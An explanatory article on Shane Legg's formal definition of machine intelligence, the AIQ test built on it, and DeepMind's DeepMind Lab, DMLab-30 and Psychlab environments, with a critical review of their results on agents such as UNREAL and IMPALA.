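# Shane Legg, DeepMind Lab and Psychlab: test environments for general agents

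## Legg's definition of intelligence and his first test of it, 2007 to 2011

Shane Legg is a machine-learning researcher from New Zealand who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. He is now chief AGI scientist at its successor, Google DeepMind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly a machine with the full breadth of human mental abilities. Legg co-wrote *DeepMind Lab* (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, 2016) with 20 others. It introduced a 3D game world where researchers can set one program many different tasks. With 12 others, he co-wrote *Psychlab* (Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a simulated psychology laboratory inside that world. *DeepMind Lab* opens with a definition of intelligence that Legg had published nine years earlier.

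Legg worked out the definition as a doctoral student in Lugano, Switzerland, with his supervisor Marcus Hutter. A short version appeared in Legg and Hutter's *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), and the full argument in their *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Existing tests did not suit machines. An IQ score places a person relative to other people, and a program built from routines for number series and shape puzzles might score respectably while being useless at everything else. In the Turing test, a machine has to pass for a human in typed conversation, and it can do better by faking typing errors and slowness at arithmetic. Legg and Hutter collected definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, looked for what they had in common, and arrived at this definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

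### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is whatever makes the choices. In AI it is usually a program, but a dog or a person pressing buttons also fits the definition. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, from a game of noughts and crosses to a simulated world. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. The reward is a number showing how good the agent's situation is, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can.

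The use of reward comes from animal training. A tester cannot explain a task to a rat, or assume that an arbitrary machine understands language, but can reward either one for the right behaviour. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that when a subject fails, it is hard to tell whether the task was too difficult or the subject never found out what the task was. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of AI that builds agents that learn by trial and error to obtain more reward.

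Their example is a game with two coins. Each round the player guesses how many heads will come up, 0, 1 or 2, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess 1, which is right half the time, while 0 and 2 are each right a quarter of the time. If the coins are weighted, a capable agent will notice after several rounds and change its guess.

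### The formula

Legg and Hutter turned their sentence into an equation, the universal intelligence measure:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

Here π is the agent and μ is one environment. The sum runs over every computable environment, meaning every one whose behaviour, including any chance events, a computer program could generate. This is the broadest version of the definition's "wide range" of environments.

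V(μ,π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on how many cycles are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle and stays with it, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 every time. After 100 cycles the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it trails by 900 to 936. The usual remedy in RL is a discount rate, which shrinks later rewards, but each choice of rate would give a different definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter therefore admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so that each environment determines how much early success counts relative to late success.

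K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long irregular string usually has no description much shorter than itself. This length depends on the programming language, so the definition needs a reference machine, a fixed language or computer for measuring complexity.

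The factor 2^(−K(μ)) then halves an environment's weight for every extra bit. The weights must be unequal because infinitely many equal positive weights would not have a finite sum. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests already rely on this principle. When asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits these four numbers and gives 58 next.

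No computer can calculate Υ exactly. Finding K for an environment requires showing that no shorter program describes it, but some shorter candidates keep running, and no general procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever stop (the halting problem). Legg and Hutter accepted this limitation because they considered a definition separate from a test. Similarly, mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity. They cannot check for every regularity, so they test for randomness with the checks they have.

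The formula ranks some agents even when their exact scores can't be computed. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does very well in one fairly complex environment but fails almost everywhere else. A crude learner that only records which actions brought reward after which observations scores higher, because it exploits simple regularities in a great many environments. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, scores highest. It weighs all computable environments consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected future reward, but like the formula, it is uncomputable.

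### A toy example

The following numbers are invented. Three environments, A, B and C, have complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits on reference machine 1. Machine 2 is a different programming language, in which A has a long description and C has a short one. A specialist earns the full reward of 1 in A and nothing in B or C, while a generalist earns 0.6 in all three.

| | Bits on machine 1 (weight) | Bits on machine 2 (weight) | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
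|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 (0.25) | 5 (0.031) | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 (0.125) | 3 (0.125) | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 5 (0.031) | 2 (0.25) | 0 | 0.6 |
| Specialist's total | 0.25 | 0.031 | | |
| Generalist's total | 0.244 | 0.244 | | |

The specialist narrowly beats the other agent on machine 1 but loses by a factor of almost eight on machine 2, even though neither agent has changed its behaviour in any environment.

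Such swings are limited because a program that translates one machine's language into the other's has a fixed length, so a change of machine can shift complexities by at most a constant number of bits. But a shift of three bits was enough to cause the swing here. Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that a new reference machine can change the relative scores of agents. They suggested restricting the choice to simple machines, and expected that switching between them would matter little for very capable agents.

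### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Their paper also sketched a practical test that would generate environments at random, run the agent in each, and combine the scores. Legg, by then at DeepMind, built it four years later with Joel Veness of the University of Alberta. They named it the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011). Their reference machine is BF, a minimal programming language. Its eight symbols move a pointer left or right along a tape of memory cells, raise or lower the number in the current cell, read an input, write an output, and open and close a loop. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments can contain chance.

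1. A generator strings together random symbols until it hits the one that ends a program. Any particular long program turns up more rarely than any particular short one, so the sampling itself supplies the weighting towards simplicity and nobody has to compute K.
2. The software strips out pointless code, such as a step right followed at once by a step left, and discards programs that lack instructions for reading input or writing output.
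3. In each cycle the agent's recent actions go onto the input tape and the program runs. Its first output symbol becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to +100, and the next becomes the observation.
4. If a program needs more than 1,000 computation steps in any cycle, the software throws it out. This disposes of the halting problem by treating a program that never stops and one that merely takes too long in the same way. About 90% of programs stay within the limit.
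5. An extra bit at the front of each program decides whether all its rewards change sign. Random play gains in one version what it loses in the other, so its expected score is zero.
6. The agent's AIQ is its average result over all the sampled programs.

Legg and Veness dropped the 2007 formula's time preference in their test. Nobody can tell in advance whether a random program will keep its total reward below 1, so they capped the reward per cycle and ran episodes of fixed length without discounting.

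They tested six kinds of agent. Random picks actions at random. Freq tracks the average reward of each action and ignores what it observes. Q(0) and Q(λ) are versions of a standard RL algorithm that estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each situation, and HLQ(λ) is a variant that adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, builds a model of its environment and plans ahead by simulation. Each test used 10,000 sampled programs, with fewer for MC-AIXI because it takes so much computation to run.

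With episodes of 100,000 cycles, the agents finished in the order just given, with Random scoring zero and MC-AIXI scoring highest. Shorter episodes lowered every learning agent's score but kept the same order, except that MC-AIXI dropped in the ranking because its complex model takes long to learn. Legg and Veness tried to modify MC-AIXI to do equally well in short episodes, but failed. An AIQ ranking therefore depends on episode length. Giving MC-AIXI more planning effort consistently raised its score, while a longer context memory seemed to stop helping beyond a depth of eight.

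Legg and Veness had expected this order and took it as a sign that the test behaves sensibly. This is fairly weak evidence, because they judged the test against their own view of which agents are cleverer, and the two highest scorers came from the researchers' own earlier work. Hutter and Legg had devised HLQ(λ), and Veness and colleagues had devised MC-AIXI. Legg and Veness acknowledge that no experiment can confirm that an intelligence test is correct. They did show that the 2007 formula, suitably approximated, runs on ordinary computers and separates weak learners from stronger ones.

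### The choice of reference machine

By then Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin had shown how badly a reference machine can distort the measure. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that for any environment there is a machine that gives it half of every agent's possible score. On this machine, the one-bit program "1" produces the favoured environment, which therefore has a weight of one half. Every other working program starts with a long run of zeros. Each zero halves the program's weight, so a long enough run makes the combined weight of all the other environments as small as desired. If the favoured environment were chess, Deep Blue would be close to the most intelligent agent there is.

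Legg and Veness called this dependence perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure. They did not dispute the proof, but replied that although bad machines exist, a fairly simple and natural one should give sensible results, and that BF, the first and only machine they had tried, did. They had also tried BF with tapes of 2, 10 and 20 symbols instead of 5, and with reward and observation in reverse order, and the results stayed qualitatively the same. These were small changes to a single language, and Legg and Veness called for tests on other machines before anyone drew firm conclusions.

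Hutter himself later cast doubt on the theory. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) concluded that the intelligence score is "entirely subjective". Under some reference machines, AIXI, which was supposed to score highest, scores arbitrarily close to the minimum. For any computable policy, there is also a reference machine under which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. One of the paper's constructions uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a prescribed policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. Nobody would choose such a machine for a real test, but excluding it then depends on requiring a "natural" machine, and the mathematics does not define "natural".

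### Should simple environments count for more?

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) criticize the weighting itself in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. They welcome judging decisions across a wide range of environments but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. People differ over what counts as simple, they argue, and they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be the true ones. They accept a preference for simple models as a practical aid to prediction, which requires no claim that the world is simple. Legg and Hutter go further and use a rule for how an agent should reason to decide how much each environment should count, but the weighting does not follow from the rule.

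*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, the length of about twelve typed characters, yet those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score. Hibbard had raised a similar complaint. In this measure programs serve as questions, longer programs pose harder questions, and harder questions arguably deserve more weight. Legg and Hutter's answer to Hibbard's version, which is reasonable but limited, is that complexity differs from difficulty. An intricate environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does, for example, is trivially easy.

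Dropping the bias does not work either. Hibbard also studied a finite version of the measure in which environments never return to an earlier state and all environments of the same size count equally. Every agent gets the same score in this version, because the past does not help to predict the future. A useful measure has to favour environments where there is something to learn. How strongly it should favour simple ones is still a matter of choice, including the choice of reference machine.

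Legg and Veness discussed how the choice of reference machine would affect the test. A machine resembling the list-based programming language Lisp would favour environments with a list structure, and a very simple machine would favour small abstract puzzles like those in IQ tests. At the other extreme, a machine that closely copied the structure of the real world would turn the measure into a simulated reality, in which each challenge came up about as often as it does in life. A moderately complex reference machine, they wrote, "might include three dimensional space and elementary physics". They considered complex machines far harder to develop and kept to BF for their first tests. DeepMind Lab, which has 3D space and game physics, came out five years later, but the 2011 paper contains no plan for such a platform.

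## DeepMind Lab, a 3D world with many tasks, 2016 to 2018

DeepMind built its 3D world for its own experiments and at first called it Labyrinth. In December 2016 the company renamed it DeepMind Lab and published the source code so that anyone could change it and add new levels. A level is a single task with its own map, rules and rewards.

### How the platform works

DeepMind Lab runs on the engine of Quake III Arena, a 1999 shooting game. The engine simulates physics and draws each scene from the agent's point of view. In *Open-sourcing DeepMind Lab*, Beattie, Leibo and colleagues (2016) describe the agent's body as a floating orb that moves with thrusters and looks around with a swivelling camera.

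The agent and the environment take turns, as in Legg and Hutter's framework. The agent observes the camera image as raw pixels. Researchers can also provide the depth at each pixel and the agent's velocity, but Beattie and colleagues found pixels and reward sufficient for training. An action can combine several movements, such as going forward, stepping sideways, jumping and looking around. In laser-tag levels, the agent can also fire at opponents.

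After each observation, the game pauses until the agent chooses its next action, so a slow program is not at a disadvantage and a fast one can run faster than real time. On a desktop computer with a graphics card, the engine produced almost 1,000 small frames per second, about 16 times the speed of a game running at 60 frames per second.

Researchers write the rules of a level in Lua, a small scripting language. They can draw the map in a level editor or type it as plain text, with an asterisk for each piece of wall and a P for a starting point. The script sets the rewards, places objects and opponents, and controls when the level restarts. It can also generate a new map for each episode, or run of a level.

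### Fixed mazes and new mazes

Beattie and colleagues present 13 example levels in four families:

- **Fruit gathering (two levels).** On a fixed map, the agent collects apples for a small reward and melons for a large one, and avoids lemons, which cost it points.
- **Fixed mazes (six levels).** The agent starts at a random place and has to reach a goal as often as it can. In three of these levels the goal never moves, and in the other three it moves at the start of each episode.
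- **New mazes (one level, `random_maze`).** The software generates an unfamiliar maze for every three-minute episode.
- **Laser tag (four levels).** The agent earns a point for each computer-controlled opponent it tags. Some arenas have slopes or pits, and in two levels the opponents' colours change at random so that the agent cannot recognise them by colour.

An agent that trains for millions of steps in a fixed maze can memorize the layout. Training adjusts the connection strengths, or weights, of its neural network until each familiar view triggers the right turn. The agent then reaches a fixed goal without exploring. If the goal moves between episodes, the agent has to search for it once per episode and remember where it is, but it can still use the layout it learned in training.

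The map in `random_maze` did not exist during training, so the agent's weights can contain only a general method for dealing with mazes, not the map itself. The best strategy is to explore quickly, keep the layout in short-term memory, and use it to return to the goal repeatedly before time runs out. A high score is therefore stronger evidence of exploration and memory than the same score in a fixed maze, but it is not proof, since an agent can also collect some reward by wandering efficiently.

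### Legg's part in the project

Legg is 20th of the 21 authors on the DeepMind Lab paper, which does not list individual contributions. He also signed the launch post, with Charles Beattie, Joel Leibo and Stig Petersen. Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues give the most specific credit for design in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016), for which they used the platform while it was still called Labyrinth. They thank Beattie, Petersen, Julian Schrittwieser and Marcus Wainwright for environment design and development. They do not name Legg, although he may have influenced the project in ways that an acknowledgement would not record.

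When DeepMind Lab launched, Legg told a reporter that DeepMind wanted agents that "can learn to perform well on a wide range of tasks", which is close to the wording of his 2007 definition of intelligence. He compared how the agents learn to how a child learns, and expected the work to help with control systems for industrial robots.

In the Daily Herald's *Google DeepMind makes AI platform available to public*, Legg said that other scientists could now check DeepMind's results and test their own agents on the same tasks. "They can try to beat our results if they want," he said. He considered the platform better than others because its world was more complex and the agent could look and move in any direction. OpenAI released a platform called Universe at almost the same time, with 1,000 games and other training environments. Legg denied that competition with OpenAI had prompted DeepMind's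 release.

Universe gathered existing software with very different screens and rules, while DeepMind Lab offers different tasks in the same sort of 3D world, with the same controls in every level.

### The argument for a 3D world

The launch post gives two reasons for building such a world. It can be used for evaluation, and general intelligence may be easier to develop there than in a simpler setting. The only known examples of general intelligence, people and other animals, came about through evolution, development and learning in a physical world. Beattie and colleagues infer that much of that intelligence may result directly from the richness of the environment and be unlikely to arise without it. They doubt that a person who grew up in a world like Space Invaders or Pac-Man would become very intelligent.

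Robots that learn in the real world are expensive and cannot practise faster than real time. A detailed virtual world avoids both problems.

This is weak evidence, because every known case comes from the same planet and nobody can separate the effect of a rich environment from everything else those animals had in common. The paper cites the philosophers John Locke and David Hume for the idea, but reports no experiment that trains similar agents in simple and rich worlds and compares them on new tasks. It is suitably cautious, describing the fraction of intelligence that depends on richness as "unknown, but potentially large".

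The argument is also in tension with the 2007 formula, which gives the most weight to the simplest environments. The two do not contradict each other, because an environment can be good for acquiring intelligence without being good for measuring it, but DeepMind Lab was meant for both.

### UNREAL's scores on Labyrinth

Jaderberg and colleagues tested a new agent, UNREAL, on 13 Labyrinth levels. UNREAL extends A3C, an earlier DeepMind agent, with extra training tasks, such as learning to change what appears on the screen. Scores were human-normalised, so 0% corresponds to random play and 100% to an expert human player.

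UNREAL averaged 87% of the human reference score and A3C averaged 54%, with medians of 92% and 45%. UNREAL reached A3C's best performance in about a tenth as many steps. It scored 116% of the human reference on a laser-tag level with slopes and equalled the reference in one of the fixed mazes with a moving goal.

These averages come from the best three of 50 training runs on each level, which used different settings. Eight of the 13 levels had a fixed map, and Jaderberg and colleagues acknowledge that agents could store the structure of the fixed mazes in their weights. A separate copy of UNREAL trained on each level, so the 87% is an average over 13 specialists produced by one learning method, whereas Legg's definition concerns a single agent that can handle many environments.

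### DMLab-30 and IMPALA

DeepMind moved closer to that definition in February 2018. *Scalable agent architecture for distributed training* (Soyer, Purves and Espeholt, 2018) announced DMLab-30, a set of 30 DeepMind Lab levels with the same controls and type of observation. The tasks include following written instructions, finding keys for locked doors, foraging for mushrooms in open country and planning a route that cannot be retraced. Four of the 30 levels come from Psychlab.

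In *IMPALA*, Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained one agent on all 30 tasks. Legg is one of the paper's 12 authors, and the announcement lists him among those who did the work, again without specifying each person's contribution.

In IMPALA, many copies of the agent, called actors, play the levels and send their experience to a central learner, which updates the neural network. The learner's network has usually changed by the time the experience arrives, so a correction called V-trace reduces the influence of actions that the updated network would be less likely to choose. IMPALA can process up to 250,000 frames per second.

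Espeholt and colleagues divided 150 actors equally among the 30 levels of DMLab-30, five to each. All the actors used the same network, which received no label identifying the level and could distinguish levels only by the images, any written instructions and the rewards.

The overall result is a mean capped human-normalised score:

Score = (1/N) Σ min[1, (s − r) / (h − r)]

The sum runs over the N = 30 levels. For each level, s is the agent's score, r is the score of random play and h is the human score. The cap of 1 prevents an agent from making up for failure on one level with superhuman play on another. The table shows how this works for five levels.

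| Level | Random | Human | Agent trained on this level alone | Single agent for all 30 | Single agent, normalised and capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select the object described in words | −0.1 | 389.5 | 324.6 | 593.1 | 100% (152% without the cap) |
| Water maze | 4.1 | 54.0 | 26.9 | 31.1 | 54% |
| Large natural landscape, fixed map | 2.2 | 36.9 | 34.7 | 12.2 | 29% |
| Laser tag, three opponents, large arena | −0.2 | 18.6 | −0.1 | 4.1 | 23% |
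| Visual search (Psychlab) | 0.1 | 78.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% |

The best single IMPALA agent averaged 49.4% over all 30 levels. A single A3C agent averaged 23.8%, and 30 separate IMPALA agents, each trained on one level, averaged 44.5%. Espeholt and colleagues attribute the single IMPALA agent's lead over the separate ones to positive transfer, meaning that practice on some tasks improved performance on others.

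Part of this lead came from population-based training, a method that adjusts the training settings during training. The 49.4% agent used it and the specialists did not. Without it, the single agent scored 46.5%, only two points above the specialists. The researchers also did not tune each specialist's settings for the level it trained on, and doing so might have narrowed the gap further.

The scores on individual levels are better evidence. The best single agent beat the specialist on 19 levels, including all four language levels, tied on three and did worse on eight. On the language level where the agent has to carry out a random instruction, the specialist scored below random play, while the single agent reached 28% of the human standard. On three of the four laser-tag levels, the specialists hardly improved on random play, but the single agent learned to tag some opponents, probably because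 it had picked up the basic skills on easier levels.

Sharing a network also hurt performance on some tasks. The largest drop was in the natural landscape with a fixed map, where the specialist came close to the human score and the single agent scored far lower. This may be because a specialist can devote its whole network to memorising one map.

Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) found in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* that IMPALA had failed some levels because they were impossible with the actions DeepMind had given it. A larger set of actions raised IMPALA's score to 58.4%.

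They then dealt with the difference in reward sizes between levels. Human scores on DMLab-30 range from 10 on one level to almost 390 on another, and levels with large rewards tend to dominate the training of a shared network. Their method, PopArt, tracks the average and spread of each level's rewards and rescales the updates so that all levels have a similar influence. This brought the score to 72.8%, seven months after the release of DMLab-30.

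Only two of the 30 levels in DMLab-30 have separate versions for testing. On the rest, researchers test the agent on the same level it trained on, although many of these levels generate new layouts. DMLab-30 is therefore a much better test of how many tasks one network can learn than of how it would handle a new one.

### How the average compares with the 2007 formula

Espeholt and colleagues' score and the universal intelligence measure both add up an agent's results over a set of environments, though they differ in instructive ways. Espeholt and colleagues do not cite the measure, and the similarity is not evidence that it guided their work.

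DMLab-30 replaces the set of all computable environments, weighted by simplicity, with 30 equally weighted tasks that people chose. This makes the score computable without a reference machine, but the choice of tasks is arbitrary, as the choice of reference machine was. For example, eight of the 30 levels belong to one family of exploration tasks, so that family determines more than a quarter of the score. A designer who preferred language tasks could have produced a different ranking of agents with the same scoring rule.

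DMLab-30 also scores agents relative to human performance, which the 2007 formula does not. Because each level's score is capped at 100% of the human score, an agent that doubles the human score on every level gets the same 100% as an agent that matches it.

The two scores also differ in how they account for learning. Under the 2007 formula, the mistakes an agent makes while learning how an environment works reduce the reward it can collect there. Espeholt and colleagues ran 500 test episodes per level after training, so a long and wasteful training period did not lower the score.

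### Two criticisms from 2016

José Hernández-Orallo, who designs tests of machine intelligence at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, doubted that agents trained in such worlds learned anything general. "If you change the colour of the maze, the system is completely lost," he said in Scientific American's *Tech Giants Open Virtual Worlds to Bevy of AI Programs*. According to the article, neural networks could quickly learn one 3D maze but could not transfer that knowledge to another.

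DeepMind researchers soon tested a version of the colour problem. In *DARLA*, Higgins, Pal and colleagues (2017) trained agents to collect cans and avoid hats in a green room, and to collect balloons and avoid cakes in both green and pink rooms. They then tested the agents with cans and hats in a pink room. Although the agents had seen pink walls in training, UNREAL transferred worse than plain A3C.

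Their own agent, DARLA, did better. It first learned to represent room colour and object type separately, so that it could later ignore the walls when deciding what to collect. But this first stage included pictures of every object in every room, so DARLA had already seen cans in pink rooms, though it had never received a reward for collecting one there.

Training with random wall patterns was a simpler remedy. In *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) used DeepMind Lab to generate 1,100 mazes, trained an A3C-based agent on up to 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. Changing the wall patterns made no significant difference.

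Dhiman and colleagues tested whether agents remembered a maze's layout by comparing the time they took to first find the goal with the time they took to return to it. An agent that remembers the way should return faster. Agents did so when they had trained on the test maze and only the goal was new, but they were not measurably faster in unseen mazes. Training on 100 mazes instead of 10 raised the reward, but going from 100 to 1,000 did not raise it significantly. On a simple square map with two routes to the goal, the agent took the shorter one 50.4% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The agents had learned to explore mazes in general but not to use what they found. The study tested only one type of agent, but it supports the more important half of Hernández-Orallo's criticism.

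Studies outside DeepMind Lab found similar results. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), agents trained on 20,000 randomly generated two-dimensional mazes still did considerably worse on new ones. *Beyond Specialization* (2026) found that, for agents navigating with laser distance sensors, the variety of map generators used in training mattered most for handling new maps. Mazes remained the hardest environment, and directions from a path-planning algorithm helped more than any other change. Random levels are harder to memorize, but an agent also needs some way to plan and remember.

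Zoubin Ghahramani, a machine-learning professor at the University of Cambridge, made the other criticism. He welcomed the release because it let researchers test each other's ideas, but called RL "very data inefficient," since people usually need far less playing time to master a game.

UNREAL's tenfold gain over A3C was progress on this point, and Soyer and colleagues report a similar gain for IMPALA. Still, IMPALA's published learning curve on DMLab-30 runs to ten billion frames. At 60 frames per second, that is more than five years of continuous play, or about two months per level. Population-based training ran 24 such agents in parallel, for a total of roughly 127 years of play.

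Later agents learned more from each frame. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented Dreamer, which learns to predict the consequences of actions and then practises on imagined sequences of events. Dreamer worked with the same settings on more than 150 tasks, including DeepMind Lab levels, and larger versions of its network needed less interaction to solve a task. Hafner and colleagues compared Dreamer with other algorithms, whereas Ghahramani's standard was how fast people learn.

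## Psychlab, psychology experiments for agents, 2018 to 2019

An agent with a high score in a DeepMind Lab maze may have a good memory, explore efficiently or just steer well, and the score does not show which. Leibo and colleagues built Psychlab because the variety that makes a rich world good for training also makes it hard to tell what an agent has learned. DeepMind's *Open-sourcing Psychlab* illustrates the problem with a shopper who comes home without an item on the list. The shopper may have overlooked it on the shelf, forgotten it, or had trouble searching and remembering at the same time.

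Psychologists handle this problem with experiments that try to isolate one broad mental ability at a time. Psychlab recreates such experiments in DeepMind Lab, so agents built for its other levels can take them without modification.

### The room and the eight tasks

The agent stands on a platform in front of a large virtual monitor. It can look at the screen, down at the ground or up at the sky, and it answers by turning its gaze to a part of the screen, much as monkeys do in eye-tracking experiments. A human subject sees the same room and controls the gaze with a mouse.

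A trial begins when the subject looks at a red cross in the middle of the screen. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. Leibo and colleagues also tried penalties for wrong answers and small rewards for looking at the cross, but agents then learned more slowly and less reliably. They released eight tasks:

| Task | What the subject has to do | Ability it targets |
|---|---|---|
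| Visual search | Find a target among other items | Selective attention |
| Continuous recognition | Indicate whether an image has appeared before | Memory for a growing list |
| Arbitrary visuomotor mapping | Look in the direction that went with an image earlier | Recall of learned pairs |
| Change detection | Compare two arrays of objects separated by a delay | Visual working memory |
| Acuity and contrast sensitivity | Find the gap in a C-shaped ring (a Landolt C) | Seeing small or faint shapes |
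| Glass pattern detection | Pick out the dot pattern that forms circles | Seeing an overall form |
| Random dot motion | Report which way most of the dots are moving | Perceiving motion amid noise |
| Multiple object tracking | Follow several identical moving circles | Attending to several objects at once |

### Thresholds and the staircase

A psychometric function plots accuracy against stimulus difficulty. In the acuity task, accuracy is high for large rings and falls to chance as they shrink. The threshold is the size at which accuracy crosses a chosen level, such as 75%. Leibo and colleagues prefer thresholds to average rewards because thresholds have meaningful units. If a job requires recognising shapes of a certain size, an agent's acuity threshold shows whether the agent might be suitable.

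To find the threshold without wasting trials, Psychlab adjusts the difficulty as the subject goes along, a method called an adaptive staircase. Each new trial is equally likely to be:

- at the current level
- one level harder
- at a level picked at random between the easiest and the current one.

The subject moves up a level after getting at least 75% of the harder trials right, and down a level after getting fewer than 50% right at the current level. The number of trials needed for a decision equals the current level, so one lucky guess can move a subject up from level 1 but not from level 5.

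Suppose an agent is at level 4 and gets three of four level-5 trials right. That is 75%, so it moves up to level 5. There it gets two of five level-6 trials right, which is too few to advance. It also gets only two of five level-5 trials right, so it drops back to level 4. If it keeps moving between these levels, many of its trials will be near the limit of its ability, and the randomly chosen easier trials will provide data for the rest of the curve.

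The staircase returns to the easiest level at the start of each three-minute episode. It also serves as a curriculum for an agent. An untrained agent answers at random, so it mostly sees easy trials until it learns to solve them. It continues to see some easy trials after that, which keeps it from forgetting how to solve them.

### UNREAL and a human observer

Leibo and colleagues tested UNREAL, the agent that had averaged 87% of the human reference score on 13 DeepMind Lab levels. As Jaderberg and colleagues describe it, UNREAL receives an 84×84-pixel image. Two convolutional layers scan the whole image for the same small visual features and pass their results to an LSTM, a network component that carries information from one step to the next. The LSTM's output determines the action and an estimate of future reward.

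UNREAL has three extra training tasks. It learns to change what appears on the screen, to predict the next reward from three recent frames, and to improve its estimates of future reward by replaying recent experience.

UNREAL's acuity curve had the same S-shape as the human observer's, but its acuity was worse even when both saw the rings at 84×84 pixels. The image therefore contained information that UNREAL failed to use. Leibo and colleagues suggest that UNREAL may lose fine detail between its convolutional layers, which skip positions as they scan the image. UNREAL was also less accurate than the human observer at moderate contrast, but more accurate on the faintest rings.

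**Glass patterns** consist of pairs of dots lined up so that the whole display seems to form circles. UNREAL and the human observer both had a coherence threshold of about 0.5, where 1 is a pattern without noise. Both also failed when each pair had one black and one white dot, a known human weakness that nobody had designed into UNREAL. UNREAL's poor acuity may have mattered less here because the agent could combine evidence from many pairs.

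In visual search, people find a pink bar among bars of other colours equally fast however many bars there are. When they search for a specific combination of colour and orientation, known as conjunction search, each additional bar adds about 50 milliseconds. The human observer in Psychlab showed this pattern. After training, the UNREAL agent was almost always right, but its response time didn't increase with the number of bars in any version of the task.

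UNREAL performed at chance on the other three tasks, which tested motion perception, change detection and object tracking, at every difficulty setting. It could not tell whether an object had changed, even with the shortest delay and the fewest objects. People's scores on change detection tests correlate strongly with fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, but that correlation need not hold for machines.

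Leibo and colleagues concluded that UNREAL has difficulty combining information over time, even though its LSTM provides a memory. The evidence from the motion task is the weakest, because UNREAL was not trained in stages as monkeys are. Monkeys first learn to look at a fixed point, then at a single target, then at a target with moving dots around it, and only then to choose a target by the direction of the dots. As Legg and Hutter had acknowledged in 2007, a subject that learns only from rewards may fail because it never found out what the task was.

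### From large targets to an artificial fovea

UNREAL's poor acuity led Leibo and colleagues to ask whether the size of an object also affects how fast the agent learns about it. They trained UNREAL to look at a letter E that appeared in one of two places. The agent learned the task with much less practice when the letter was large.

They then showed two objects at once. Looking at the target on the left earned 2 points, and looking at the lure on the right earned 1. When the two were the same size, UNREAL tended to learn to choose the target. When the lure was larger, it tended to settle on the lure instead. It probably learned early that the lure earned points, and then had too little experience of the smaller target to discover that it earned more.

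Leibo and colleagues suspect that UNREAL learns faster about larger objects because of weight sharing. A convolutional network uses the same weights at every position in the image and adds up the corrections from all of them. A larger object covers more positions, so if it is linked to reward, it produces a larger total correction and faster learning. This is plausible, but they did not compare UNREAL with a network that lacks weight sharing.

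Based on this explanation, Leibo and colleagues tried to improve UNREAL by imitating the fovea, the small central part of the retina where human vision is sharpest. They rendered the scene at 168×168 pixels and kept 84 rows and 84 columns, most of them near the centre. This made objects in the middle of the view take up more of the image without changing the size of UNREAL's network.

They expected this to help in laser tag, where the agent aims at its opponents and so usually has them near the centre of its view. UNREAL's score rose on all eight laser-tag levels. This is the study's most persuasive result, because they used a finding from a simple laboratory task to correctly predict an improvement on existing, much more complicated levels. The cause is still unclear, because the artificial fovea both enlarged central objects and showed them in finer detail, and either change could have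 helped. Enlarging the centre of the ordinary 84×84 image would have separated the two effects.

### How far the comparison with humans holds

All the human results came from one expert observer, who also co-wrote the paper. One observer is enough to show that a task can reproduce a well-known effect, but not to show how much people differ. UNREAL was the only agent tested, so other agents may not share its weaknesses.

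The game window was larger at higher resolutions, so the observer's better acuity at 640×640 pixels may partly reflect the bigger picture. Window size does not explain why UNREAL did worse than the observer at 84×84, where the observer also had the small window.

Psychlab measures reaction times in game steps. The game runs at 60 steps per second for people, and a different speed would change their times, so Leibo and colleagues allow only qualitative comparisons between people and agents. It is fair to compare a rising line of reaction times with a flat one, but not to say that an agent is 200 milliseconds faster than a person.

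People and agents also learn the tasks differently. A person can follow spoken instructions and usually finishes within an hour. UNREAL, like a laboratory monkey, has to work out the task from rewards through long practice. Leibo and colleagues warn that such practice can involve slow forms of learning, such as habit formation, that play little part in a short human session. An agent and a person with the same score may therefore have learned the task in different ways.

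### Does machine search have to be flat?

DeepMind concluded from UNREAL's search times that agents "appear only to have parallel mechanisms", meaning that they examine all the items at once. That conclusion is too broad to draw from one agent. The result was also predictable, as Leibo and colleagues say, because a convolutional network does the same amount of computation however many bars an image contains.

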